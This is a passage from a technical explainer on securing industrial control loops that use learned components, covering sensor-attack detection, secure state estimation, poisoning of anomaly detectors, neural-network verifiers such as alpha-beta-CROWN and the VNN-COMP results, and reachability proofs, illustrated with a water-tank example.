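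They applied the measure to Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. In one of its tanks, the controller closes the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an undetected error of 0.3 m is enough to cause a spill. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. The simple residual test prevented a spill only at very low thresholds, which produced many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented a spill with a false alarm about every 170 minutes, or about eight a day. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms.

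The quality of the model matters as much as the test. Another SWaT stage controls the acidity of the water, which follows no simple balance. A pH below 5 damages membranes and pipes. An undetected attack needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5 with the best of three models, and less than three minutes with the other two. No setting prevented such an attack from doing so indefinitely. On recordings from a large US water utility, CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the simple test, and a model that linked two related signals did better than separate models for each. But if an intruder controls every sensor and actuator, the residual can stay at zero while the plant moves to an unsafe state.

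In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) considered an intruder who controls all the sensors but none of the actuators and avoids raising an alarm. They compared the bound on the estimation error under such an attack with the bound in normal operation. If the bound under attack is no larger, a controller designed for normal errors remains safe. Engineers can check this in advance because the comparison depends only on the process model, the estimator, the disturbances and the alarm threshold.

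If the threshold is just high enough to prevent all false alarms, the calculated bound under attack is larger than the normal one, except in rare cases where the two are equal. Stafström and colleagues conclude that a plant's operators probably have to tolerate some false alarms if they want to rely on its normal error bound. Otherwise, they can design for the larger bound, which reduces performance, or give the sensors less weight in the estimate. Giving the sensors no weight would remove the intruder's influence but make the sensors useless.

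None of this works for a process that does not settle by itself. The tank does not settle because, at a fixed valve opening, any surplus inflow keeps raising the level. An undetected error in the estimate of its state can grow in the same way. Stafström and colleagues suggest using a local controller to stabilize the process. In practice, this controller needs readings that the intruder cannot access.

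### Recovering the true state from partly false readings

If an intruder can alter only some of the sensors, software may be able to recover the correct state as well as raise an alarm. Secure state estimation does this by extending voting to sensors that measure different quantities, using the process model to relate them. It makes an assumption about how many sensors are affected, but not about the size or timing of the false values.

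*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012; journal version 2014) derives the limit on how many corrupted sensors an estimator can tolerate in a linear system, where the next state and the readings are weighted sums of the current state and the commands. The limit depends on whether the system is observable, meaning that its readings over time determine its state uniquely. In the form given in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013), an estimator can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

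To see why the number is 2s, suppose that removing some group of 2s sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states, A and B, produce identical readings on all the remaining sensors. If half of the removed group reports what it would in state A and the other half reports what it would in state B, either the state is A and the second half is corrupted, or the state is B and the first half is. Each explanation requires only s corrupted sensors, so no algorithm can determine which is correct.

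Each of the three level sensors can determine the tank's level by itself, so the system remains observable after any two are removed. This means the tank tolerates one corrupted sensor. Tolerating two would require at least five sensors. Suppose the sensors read 1.00, 1.58 and 1.61 m. A level of 1.00 m would mean that two sensors are corrupted, while a level near 1.6 m would mean that only one is. If at most one is corrupted, the level must be near 1.6 m, which agrees with the median.

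In general, corrupted sensors must make up less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate corruption up to this limit, but "almost all" is used in the mathematical sense, which covers systems with arbitrary coefficients. In a real plant, most sensors respond to only a few quantities. If only two of 20 sensors carry information about the level in one tank, removing them makes that level unobservable, so the plant cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor there.

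The calculation can also be slow. Finding how many corrupted sensors can be tolerated may mean testing every subset of sensors, and 20 sensors have about a million subsets. Recovering the state exactly is, in general, a hard search problem. Fawzi and colleagues offer a much faster approximation, but it works only under a stricter condition.

The basic theorem assumes exact readings from the uncorrupted sensors and a perfect model. Later work relaxes both assumptions:

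- Pajic, Lee and Pappas (2017), in *Attack-resilient state estimation for noisy dynamical systems*, showed that with bounded noise the worst-case error grows only in proportion to the noise, so an intruder cannot use the noise to cause an unlimited error.
- *Robustness of Attack-Resilient State Estimators* gives a bound on the error that comes from an inaccurate model, and treats delays and poorly synchronized clocks as further model errors.
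- *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* (2018) aims for a bounded error instead of exact recovery. The plant may then need fewer sensors, because parts of the state that settle by themselves no longer have to be observable.
- *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) extends the approach to a class of nonlinear systems. Its error bound depends on disturbances, noise and sampling, but not on the attack.

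In a safety claim, these bounds can replace the error bound of a single sensor. They still depend on s, which the engineer has to justify from the design of the plant. Fawzi and colleagues note that a false signal on a communication link has the same effect as a corrupted sensor, so tolerating one corrupted sensor does not help if all three level sensors share a network device. It also does not help if one physical change, such as a lighter liquid, makes all three sensors wrong. Separate wiring or a different type of instrument may therefore improve safety more than two additional sensors of the same kind. An inaccurate model creates residuals even when every sensor works. The estimator may then reject a correct reading, or the engineer has to allow for so much model error that real faults go unnoticed.

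### Learned detectors on a simulator and a real plant

Large plants have hundreds of signals and often no accurate model that covers all of them. A learned detector is trained on records of normal operation and scores each new set of readings by how unusual it is. Some detectors are neural networks. Others use older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how the signals vary together and flags readings that do not fit them.

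*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, Argonne National Laboratory, October 2026) compared 11 detectors on two systems. One was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant often used as a benchmark, with 53 signals. The other was a real test loop that uses liquid sodium to carry heat, with 143 signals. Blakely capped false alarms at 0.1% of normal samples, which is about three a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

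The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged. The disturbances were moderate, with readings often outside the usual values but still within the permitted range.

| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Growing noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
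| Related signals shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Old readings in place of live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did well on part of the simulator test but almost failed on the real plant. The contrast was even sharper for detectors that model statistical dependencies between signals. They flagged at least 84% of the samples for five disturbances on the simulator, but for only one disturbance on the plant. An engineer who had tested them only on the simulator would have greatly overestimated how well they work.

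The classical detectors performed best, though the table somewhat overstates their advantage because it shows the best of four classical detectors for each disturbance but the best of only two neural ones. A plant that wanted all the classical results would have to run several detectors, and four of them could produce up to 12 false alarms a day. However, the rates are percentages of samples, not incidents, so flagging only 6% of the samples during an oscillation would still produce about seven alarms an hour, which an operator might well notice.

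No detector flagged old readings that replaced live ones. The old readings were recorded during normal operation, so their values and the relations between them look normal. A process model that also uses the current commands can reveal the substitution, but only if the plant has changed since the old readings were recorded.

Some failures follow from how a detector calculates its score. One classical method uses only how fast the signals change. A constant offset does not alter the rate of change, so on the plant this method detected offsets no better than chance. It also gave frozen sensors lower anomaly scores than working ones, because a frozen signal has no noise. PCA, which compares levels, separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. A plant therefore benefits from combining detectors that measure different things.

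Blakely also tested a plain limit alarm on the plant. It produced no false alarms, but it detected nothing at moderate severity. Even at the highest severity, its median detection rate over eight disturbances was 11%.

The disturbances were not designed to evade any particular detector, so an intruder who knew the detector could evade it more often. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because Blakely set the thresholds on data used to train the detectors. Of the labelled segments in the plant's record, 96% were steady operation and none were startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better when a process changes a lot, but could not test this. The results therefore provide little evidence about startups like the one at Texas City.

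### Detectors trained on contaminated data

A learned detector also depends on its training data. If attack records in that data are labelled "normal", through manipulation or by mistake, the detector may later accept similar attacks. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues tested this effect on 11 detectors using data from the SWaT plant. They contaminated the training data by 1% to 10% and left the test data clean.

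Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of attack records a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives each detector's results after clean training and its largest drop in F1 under any contamination.

| Detector | F1, clean training | Attack records missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural, uses sequences) | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
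| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder (neural) | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based score | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
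| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five detectors that scored highest after training on clean data also lost the most when the training data was contaminated. With 1% contamination, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score fell from 0.848 to 0.335, and the LSTM autoencoder's fell from 0.881 to 0.440. Local outlier factor, angle-based detection and nearest neighbours each missed more than about 70% of attack records in at least one test.

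These three methods score a new record by comparing it with the closest training records, so a few mislabelled attack records are enough to make a similar attack look normal. PCA and the histogram method summarize the whole training set, so a small share of bad records changes them less. Random noise in the normal records had little effect on any detector at the one noise level tested.

A detector with a small loss can still perform poorly. Isolation forest lost nothing, but it already missed 42% of the attack records. PCA and the support vector machine offered the best compromise in this test, although each missed about 30% of the attack records. False alarm rates also differ more than the F1 scores suggest. The published averages imply that PCA wrongly flagged roughly 0.14% of normal records after training on clean data, compared with about 1.5% for local outlier factor. At one decision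 every 30 seconds, that would be about 4 false alarms a day for PCA and more than 40 for local outlier factor.

The test favored the detectors in two ways. Ozbek and colleagues set every alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled examples of attacks, which few plants have. For all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, they also split the records into training and test sets at random, so a test record could come from almost the same moment as a training record. They did not search for the most damaging contamination. They cite earlier work outside industrial control in which deliberately chosen training data distorted PCA detectors, so PCA's stability in this test is evidence about careless or simple contamination, not about contamination by a determined intruder.

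## Proving limits on a single AI output

Checks on sensor readings always let some error through, so an engineer also needs to know how an AI model responds to slightly wrong readings. Testing shows this only for the readings tried. A neural-network verifier is a program that checks whether the model's output stays within stated limits for every input within the error bound.

Suppose the true level in the example tank is 1.0 m and the error bound is 0.1 m. The reading can then be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 m, and the engineer wants limits on the valve command that hold for every reading in that range.

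### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values after each operation in the network. The one-neuron controller computes the valve command as max(0, 2y − 1), where the reading y is between 0.9 and 1.1 m. Doubling y gives 1.8 to 2.2, and subtracting 1 gives 0.8 to 1.2. These values are all positive, so taking the maximum with zero doesn't change them. The valve command therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These limits are exact because readings of 0.9 and 1.1 m produce them.

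In larger networks, the limits often come out too wide. The operation max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and many networks contain thousands of them. Take just two, which receive the same quantity z with opposite signs:

max(0, z) + max(0, −z)

If z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, each term lies between 0 and 0.2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.4 for their sum. Reaching 0.4 would require z to be 0.2 and −0.2 at the same time. The sum equals the absolute value of z, which never exceeds 0.2.

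Interval arithmetic is still sound, meaning that an unsafe system never passes the check as long as the method's stated assumptions hold. The limits it computes can be too wide but never too narrow. The excess width tends to grow from layer to layer, so the method fails to prove many true statements.

### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how the terms depend on z. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

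αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper lines for the two terms are

max(0, z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.1

max(0, −z) ≤ −0.5z + 0.1

When the verifier adds them, z cancels and the upper limit is 0.2, the true value. If the range of z does not cross zero, as in the tank, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and the method adds no error.

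For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, until only a weighted sum of the original readings remains. The largest value of this sum is easy to calculate. The whole pass takes about as long as one backward pass in ordinary training, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers.

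### Branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation can also give limits that are too wide. Consider

max(0, z) − max(0, z − 0.1)

with z again between −0.2 and 0.2. This small network passes on values between 0 and 0.1 and cuts off anything outside them, so its true maximum is 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.2. Linear relaxation gives 0.15 with the best choice of α, which is 0.5.

Branch-and-bound splits the range and bounds the output on each part separately. For z between −0.2 and 0, both terms are zero. For z between 0 and 0.2, the term max(0, z) equals z, and max(0, z − 0.1) is at least z − 0.1, so the difference is at most 0.1. The difference stays within 0.1 on both parts, which proves the limit for the whole range.

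In a larger problem, the verifier sets aside every part that passes and splits the rest again. When there are several readings, a common rule is to multiply the width of each reading's range by its weight in the linear bound and split the reading with the largest product. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases.

### The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN

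The verifier in the tutorial, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines these methods. "Alpha" refers to the slope α, which the program adjusts to tighten the limits, and "beta" to the numbers it uses to account for splits on neurons. In a typical run, as Li and colleagues describe it, the program first searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks the limit, by repeatedly changing trial inputs to push the output toward the limit. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds once for the whole range. If these are too loose, it starts branch-and-bound and processes up to tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

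The run ends with one of three answers:

- "Verified" means that the limit holds for every input in the range.
- "Falsified" means that the program has found a counterexample. If the engineer asks whether the tank's valve command stays below 1.15, a reading of 1.1 m disproves it, because the command is then 1.2.
- "Unknown" means that the time ran out before the program could prove or disprove the limit.

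An engineer who gets "unknown" can allow more time, assume a smaller error bound or retrain the network. The limit counts as unproven in a safety claim until one of these succeeds.

The input range must be a box, in which each reading varies independently. Real readings are often related, so a counterexample may combine values that could never occur together. The engineer can exclude such combinations by asking the program to prove that either the combination is impossible or the output stays within its limits. The program also accepts formulas that combine a network with other equations, so the limit can apply to a physical quantity calculated from the output.

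### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU whose input range crosses zero has two cases, so 30 such neurons have more than a billion combinations. Branch-and-bound can usually rule out most of them early, but in the worst case the number it must check grows exponentially with the number of these neurons.

Exact verification is NP-complete in general (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). It belongs to a large group of equivalent problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case. Another problem in the group is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A test set by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turns such formulas into ReLU networks. Each input stands for one variable, and the output can reach 1 on allowed inputs only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network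 could therefore also decide quickly whether any such formula has a solution.

The worst case need not occur in practice. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100 of Manino's networks, which had up to 100 variables each. Zhou and colleagues also reduce the work by using bounds already calculated to remove regions of the input range that need no further checking. On some problems, this cut the number of parts by up to 96%.

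### Network sizes and solve rates in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Networks and specifications became larger and more complex in each of its first three years, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), verifying 1,982 and falsifying 1,182.

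Nearly a third of the problems came from one set of small text classifiers, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest. The table shows how much its results varied.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Verified | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
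| Power-system optimisation | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network was easy to verify, partly because some of its problems changed only a few pixels. The vision transformers were harder, despite being about 2,000 times smaller, because they contain operations that straight lines enclose less tightly than a ReLU and because the designers had removed the easy problems. Virtual sensors and controllers often have few inputs and small networks, which makes them easier to verify, but competition averages can't predict whether limits can be proved for a particular one.

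A "verified" answer is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organizers counted one of alpha-beta-CROWN's answers as wrong, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 problems. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

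Some errors may have gone unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT returned "verified" for all 200 problems, including the 77 that alpha-beta-CROWN could not solve. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this set is a weak test of whether the additional answers are right. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. An engineer can reduce the risk of missing such errors by running two independently written verifiers. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every "verified" answer to come with a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

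Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round each intermediate result, and different computers may round differently. An output proven to stay just within its limit can therefore cross that limit on the controller. The organizers had to allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on outputs when they checked counterexamples. In a plant, the simplest precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the one needed.

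### Training networks for verification

An engineer can also make the network easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error on recorded data. Certified training reduces the largest error that the verifier cannot rule out. For each record, the training program calculates a lower and an upper limit on the output for all readings within the error bound. It then adjusts the network to reduce

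max((lower limit − true value)², (upper limit − true value)²)

Certified training makes the output less sensitive to errors and tightens the calculated limits. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated four-rotor drone, alpha-beta-CROWN verified a controller produced by certified training five times faster than one trained only on counterexamples.

A network that doesn't respond to small errors is less accurate, because it also doesn't respond to small real differences. The tank controller has a similar trade-off. Halving its gain from 2 to 1 narrows the range of valve commands from 0.8–1.2 to 0.9–1.1, but the controller then removes only a tenth of the deviation each minute instead of a fifth.

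Image classifiers in the competition were less accurate when they had to tolerate larger errors, and fewer of their answers could be proved correct. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network had to tolerate an error of 2 in each pixel value, on a scale of 255. It classified 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved the answer correct under every allowed error for 66.0%. For a network that had to tolerate an error of 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

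A more accurate network can have a weaker guarantee. A wider network trained for the smaller error was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4%, but the proven share was only 60.3%. One reason is that 14% of its proofs were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, compared with 7% for the narrower network.

### A virtual sensor for fuel injection

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes an early industrial case from engine control, a virtual sensor built at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch. The virtual sensor estimates how much fuel has entered an engine, using a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. Its neural network has only 32 hidden neurons because it must fit on an engine controller.

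The researchers set the error bound at 1% for the series and 0.1% for the single reading, based on the noise in their measurements. They trained the network in four ways and tested each version on 1,000 records. The table gives the average error relative to the true quantity.

| Training | Clean readings | Random noise | Exact worst case | Worst case by fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 8.76% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
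| Ordinary, with noisy examples | 6.79% | 7.86% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Certified | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Certified for large quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Random noise raised the ordinary network's error by only about two percentage points, while the worst combination of equally small errors in the readings raised it to almost seven times its normal value. A test with random noise alone would therefore have made the network look robust. Random noise is very unlikely to produce the worst combination, but someone manipulating the readings could choose it.

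Certified training cut the exact worst case by nearly two thirds but raised the ordinary error by about four points. It also brought the fast bound within 0.33 points of the exact value, which matters for larger networks, where an exact calculation may take too long. The exact calculation here took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 records.

Accuracy matters most when the engine injects a lot of fuel, so the researchers also applied certified training only to quantities above 60% of the maximum. In that range, the guaranteed error fell from 17.78% to 10.69%, while the ordinary error rose only from 2.7% to 3%. For the smallest quantities, the worst-case error was still above 100%.

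All the guarantees are averages over the test records. A single estimate can be off by much more than 16.51%, and the guarantees do not extend to operating conditions that the records do not represent.

### Aircraft parts and power systems

Two sets of problems in the 2026 competition come from later industrial applications. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 inputs, mostly sensor readings over time. Some problems change 2 to 16 of these inputs by 5% to 40% and test whether the estimate stays within its limits. Others test whether the estimate moves in the right direction when an input rises or falls, or stays in an expected range under given conditions. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, but this does not mean that the networks are safe, because in 17 of the problems the network broke the required property.

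The power-system networks predict how to run generators for a given demand, which normally requires a slow optimisation. Researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory added equations to each network that calculate how far its prediction violates physical and operating limits, including those on the balance of power at each node, the load on transmission lines and the voltage. The verifier can therefore prove limits on quantities that grid operators care about. However, the researchers chose the changes in demand and the permitted violations partly so that a simple search would find no counterexample. The 62 verified problems show that the method can handle such networks, but not that the permitted violations would be acceptable in a real grid.

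### What the proof leaves out

The verifier takes the output limits as given, and they may be wrong. A valve command of 0.8 is harmless when the tank level is 1.0 m, but at 1.49 m it would make the tank overflow within a minute. For a virtual sensor, the limits have to refer to the true value, which the engineer knows only for recorded cases. Requiring only that small changes in the readings cause small changes in the estimate is not enough, because a useless network that always gives the same estimate would meet that requirement.

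The proof also applies only while the sensor error stays within the error bound. In the earlier example of a level sensor stuck at 0.9 m, the error exceeds the bound of 0.1 m after five minutes. The valve command still stays within the proven limits of 0.8 to 1.2 until the tank overflows, so a check on the output would not raise an alarm.

Even when the sensor error stays within its bound, its effects can build up. If the sensor always reads 10 cm low and the true level starts at 1.0 m, the first command is 0.8 and the level rises by 2 cm in the first minute. The controller then opens the valve further as the reading rises, and the level settles at 1.1 m. However, the proven limits alone do not rule out the same 2 cm rise every minute, which would fill the tank in 25 minutes. Proving that the level settles requires analyzing the controller and the tank together over many steps. *Lur'e-Postnikov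 Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) addresses this problem for control loops that contain neural-network virtual sensors.

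## Proving that the whole control loop stays safe

Each valve command changes the level, which affects the next reading and the next command. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can tolerate small errors at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because the effects accumulate. They class most of the verification tools they survey as step-wise, meaning the tools examine one decision at a time.

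Rejecting any command that leads directly to an unsafe state is not enough, because the harmful command may come many steps before the accident. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. It has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

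Let x be the state of the process and e the sensor error, so that the controller π receives x + e and gives the command π(x + e). If f is the process model, which gives the next state for any state and command, the whole loop becomes a single equation:

x' = f(x, π(x + e))

The controller is now part of the system, and the only outside input is the error. Disturbances to the process can be added as further inputs.

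A reachable set contains all the states a system can get to from given starting states. Forward analysis begins with the set of starting states, R₀, and calculates one set after another:

Rₖ₊₁ = all values of f(x, π(x + e)) for x in Rₖ and |e| ≤ ε

where ε is the error bound. If none of the sets up to Rₖ contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for k steps.

Backward analysis begins with the unsafe states, B₀, and looks for states that can lead to them:

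Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ, plus every x for which some error |e| ≤ ε puts f(x, π(x + e)) in Bₖ

The system is safe for k steps if no starting state lies in Bₖ.

Suppose the error bound for the tank were 0.6 m. The worst case for an overflow is a reading that is always 0.6 m too low. The tank can then overflow within one minute from any level above 1.475 m, and within two minutes from any level above about 1.444 m. After nine steps, the backward set includes the target level of 1.0 m.

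Computers can seldom calculate these sets exactly when a neural network is in the loop, so they calculate larger sets that are certain to contain the true ones. As with interval arithmetic, the result is sound, but the calculation may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

### The tank with a sensor error of up to 10 cm

If the error bound is again 0.1 m and the level starts between 0.9 and 1.1 m, the reading lies between 0.8 and 1.2 m, and the valve command between 0.6 and 1.4. Over one minute, these commands change the level by −4 to +4 cm. An engineer who treats the level and the command as independent adds this range of changes to the range of starting levels and gets a next level of 0.86 to 1.14 m.

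This range is wider than the first, so it proves nothing about later steps. Repeating the calculation widens the range further, to about 0.81 to 1.19 m, and after seven minutes the upper limit is above the rim of the tank. The calculation includes combinations of level and command that cannot occur. For example, a level of 1.1 m with a command of 0.6 would require a reading of 0.8 m, which is an error of 30 cm.

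The earlier equation for the tank with a sensor error keeps the link between level and command, because it already contains the controller's formula. Rearranged, it reads

h' = 0.8h + 0.2 − 0.2e

The next level is highest when h = 1.1 and e = −0.1, which gives 0.88 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 1.10 m. It is lowest when h = 0.9 and e = 0.1, which gives 0.90 m. A level that starts between 0.90 and 1.10 m is therefore still in that range a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that.

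The range is an invariant set, which means that the system cannot leave it once inside, under any allowed sensor error. A set S is invariant if f(x, π(x + e)) is in S for every x in S and every allowed error e. Checking a single time step therefore proves that a system that starts in S stays there indefinitely. The proof holds for any pattern of errors up to 10 cm, whether they come from noise, drift or manipulation.

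The tank can tolerate much larger errors without overflowing. At a level of 1.5 m with a reading 0.5 m too low, the controller receives 1.0 m and sets the valve to 1, so the level stays at 1.5 m. Lower starting levels lead to lower next levels under the same error. All levels up to 1.5 m therefore form an invariant set for any error bound up to 0.5 m. This extends the original claim about the tank, which assumed a perfect sensor.

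### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Few systems are simple enough for an engineer to find an invariant set by hand. The usual approach is to look for a certificate, a function of the state whose properties prove safety without following the system step by step.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. For a process that changes continuously, the corresponding condition is that V falls at a rate of at least κV. In the tank with a perfect sensor, V can be the distance from the target, |h − 1|. For levels between 0.5 and 1.5 m, κ is then 0.2.

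With sensor errors, V cannot keep shrinking all the way to zero. Li and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for systems with bounded disturbances:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(e)

Here ψ(e) is an allowance for the error. If ψ(e) never exceeds ν, the set of states with V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant for any ρ ≥ ν/κ, provided that the condition holds throughout the set. For the tank, V(h') ≤ 0.8V(h) + 0.2|e|. With errors of up to 0.1 m, ν = 0.02 and ν/κ = 0.1, which again gives the range from 0.90 to 1.10 m.

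A barrier function B draws a line between the states that the system can reach and the unsafe ones. It has three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every allowed error

For the tank, B(h) = h − 1.5 meets all three conditions with an error bound of 0.5 m. This proves that the tank never overflows, but not that the level settles near the target. Some controllers also use barrier functions during operation to limit their commands.

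A verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN can check these conditions when the controller, and often the certificate too, is a neural network. It needs a box of states as input, but the set V(x) ≤ ρ usually has a curved edge. Even a valid certificate would often fail a check that V shrinks everywhere in a box around that set. Li and colleagues instead use the verifier to prove that, for each state in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V shrinks and the next state stays in the box. Finding a suitable V is often harder than checking it, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

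### Joining the controller, the estimator and the error

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply backward analysis to systems that estimate their state from imperfect sensors. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, describes the loop as

rate of change of x = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d)

The function p turns the state into an observation, such as a camera image. The estimator q estimates the state from the observation, with error e. The controller π computes a command from the estimate, and d stands for other disturbances. Because the controller is fixed, only e and d remain as inputs, and the analysis assumes the worst values of both at every moment.

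Lin and colleagues replace the observation and the estimator with the true state plus a bounded error. This is always possible if the bound is large enough, but a larger bound makes safety harder to prove. With this replacement, they do not have to analyze the neural network that interprets the images, because they need only a bound on its errors.

The program gives each state on a grid a margin, typically its distance from the nearest failure state. Failure states have a margin of zero or less. The program then works backwards from the end of the run to calculate the smallest margin that errors could lead to from each grid point. The points where this smallest margin is zero or less form the backward reachable set.

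Each grid point represents one state instead of a range, so the grid preserves the link that the first tank calculation lost. At a tank level of 1.1 m, the reading lies between 1.0 and 1.2 m, the command between 1.0 and 1.4, and the next level between 1.06 and 1.10 m. The program can find the worst error exactly for a controller with a simple formula, but for a neural network it uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the command at each grid point, so the computed unsafe set can be larger than the true one.

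### A taxiing aircraft

In the first case study, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A short formula with two gains turns these estimates into a steering command. Getting 10 m or more from the centreline counts as a failure.

Lin and colleagues ran the network on test images from a flight simulator and recorded its errors. They then set error bounds that each covered a different share of the errors, and calculated the unsafe states for each bound. An aircraft starting on the centreline stayed safe for 20 seconds with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics card.

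At a coverage of 0.997, the proof no longer held for the original gains. The researchers found other gains that were safe at this coverage, and their analysis showed why some choices failed. With a high gain on the distance from the centreline, the aircraft overcorrected when the estimate was wrong. With a high gain on heading, it could drift off the runway while the estimates indicated it was aligned.

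The proof applies only if every error in the run stays within the bounds, so a coverage of 0.9968 does not mean that the aircraft is safe with a probability of 99.68%. If the network processed one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. Such a run might still end safely, but the proof does not guarantee it. The coverage comes from simulated images, so real weather or a dirty lens could change it.

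### A rover in the dark, and what random runs missed

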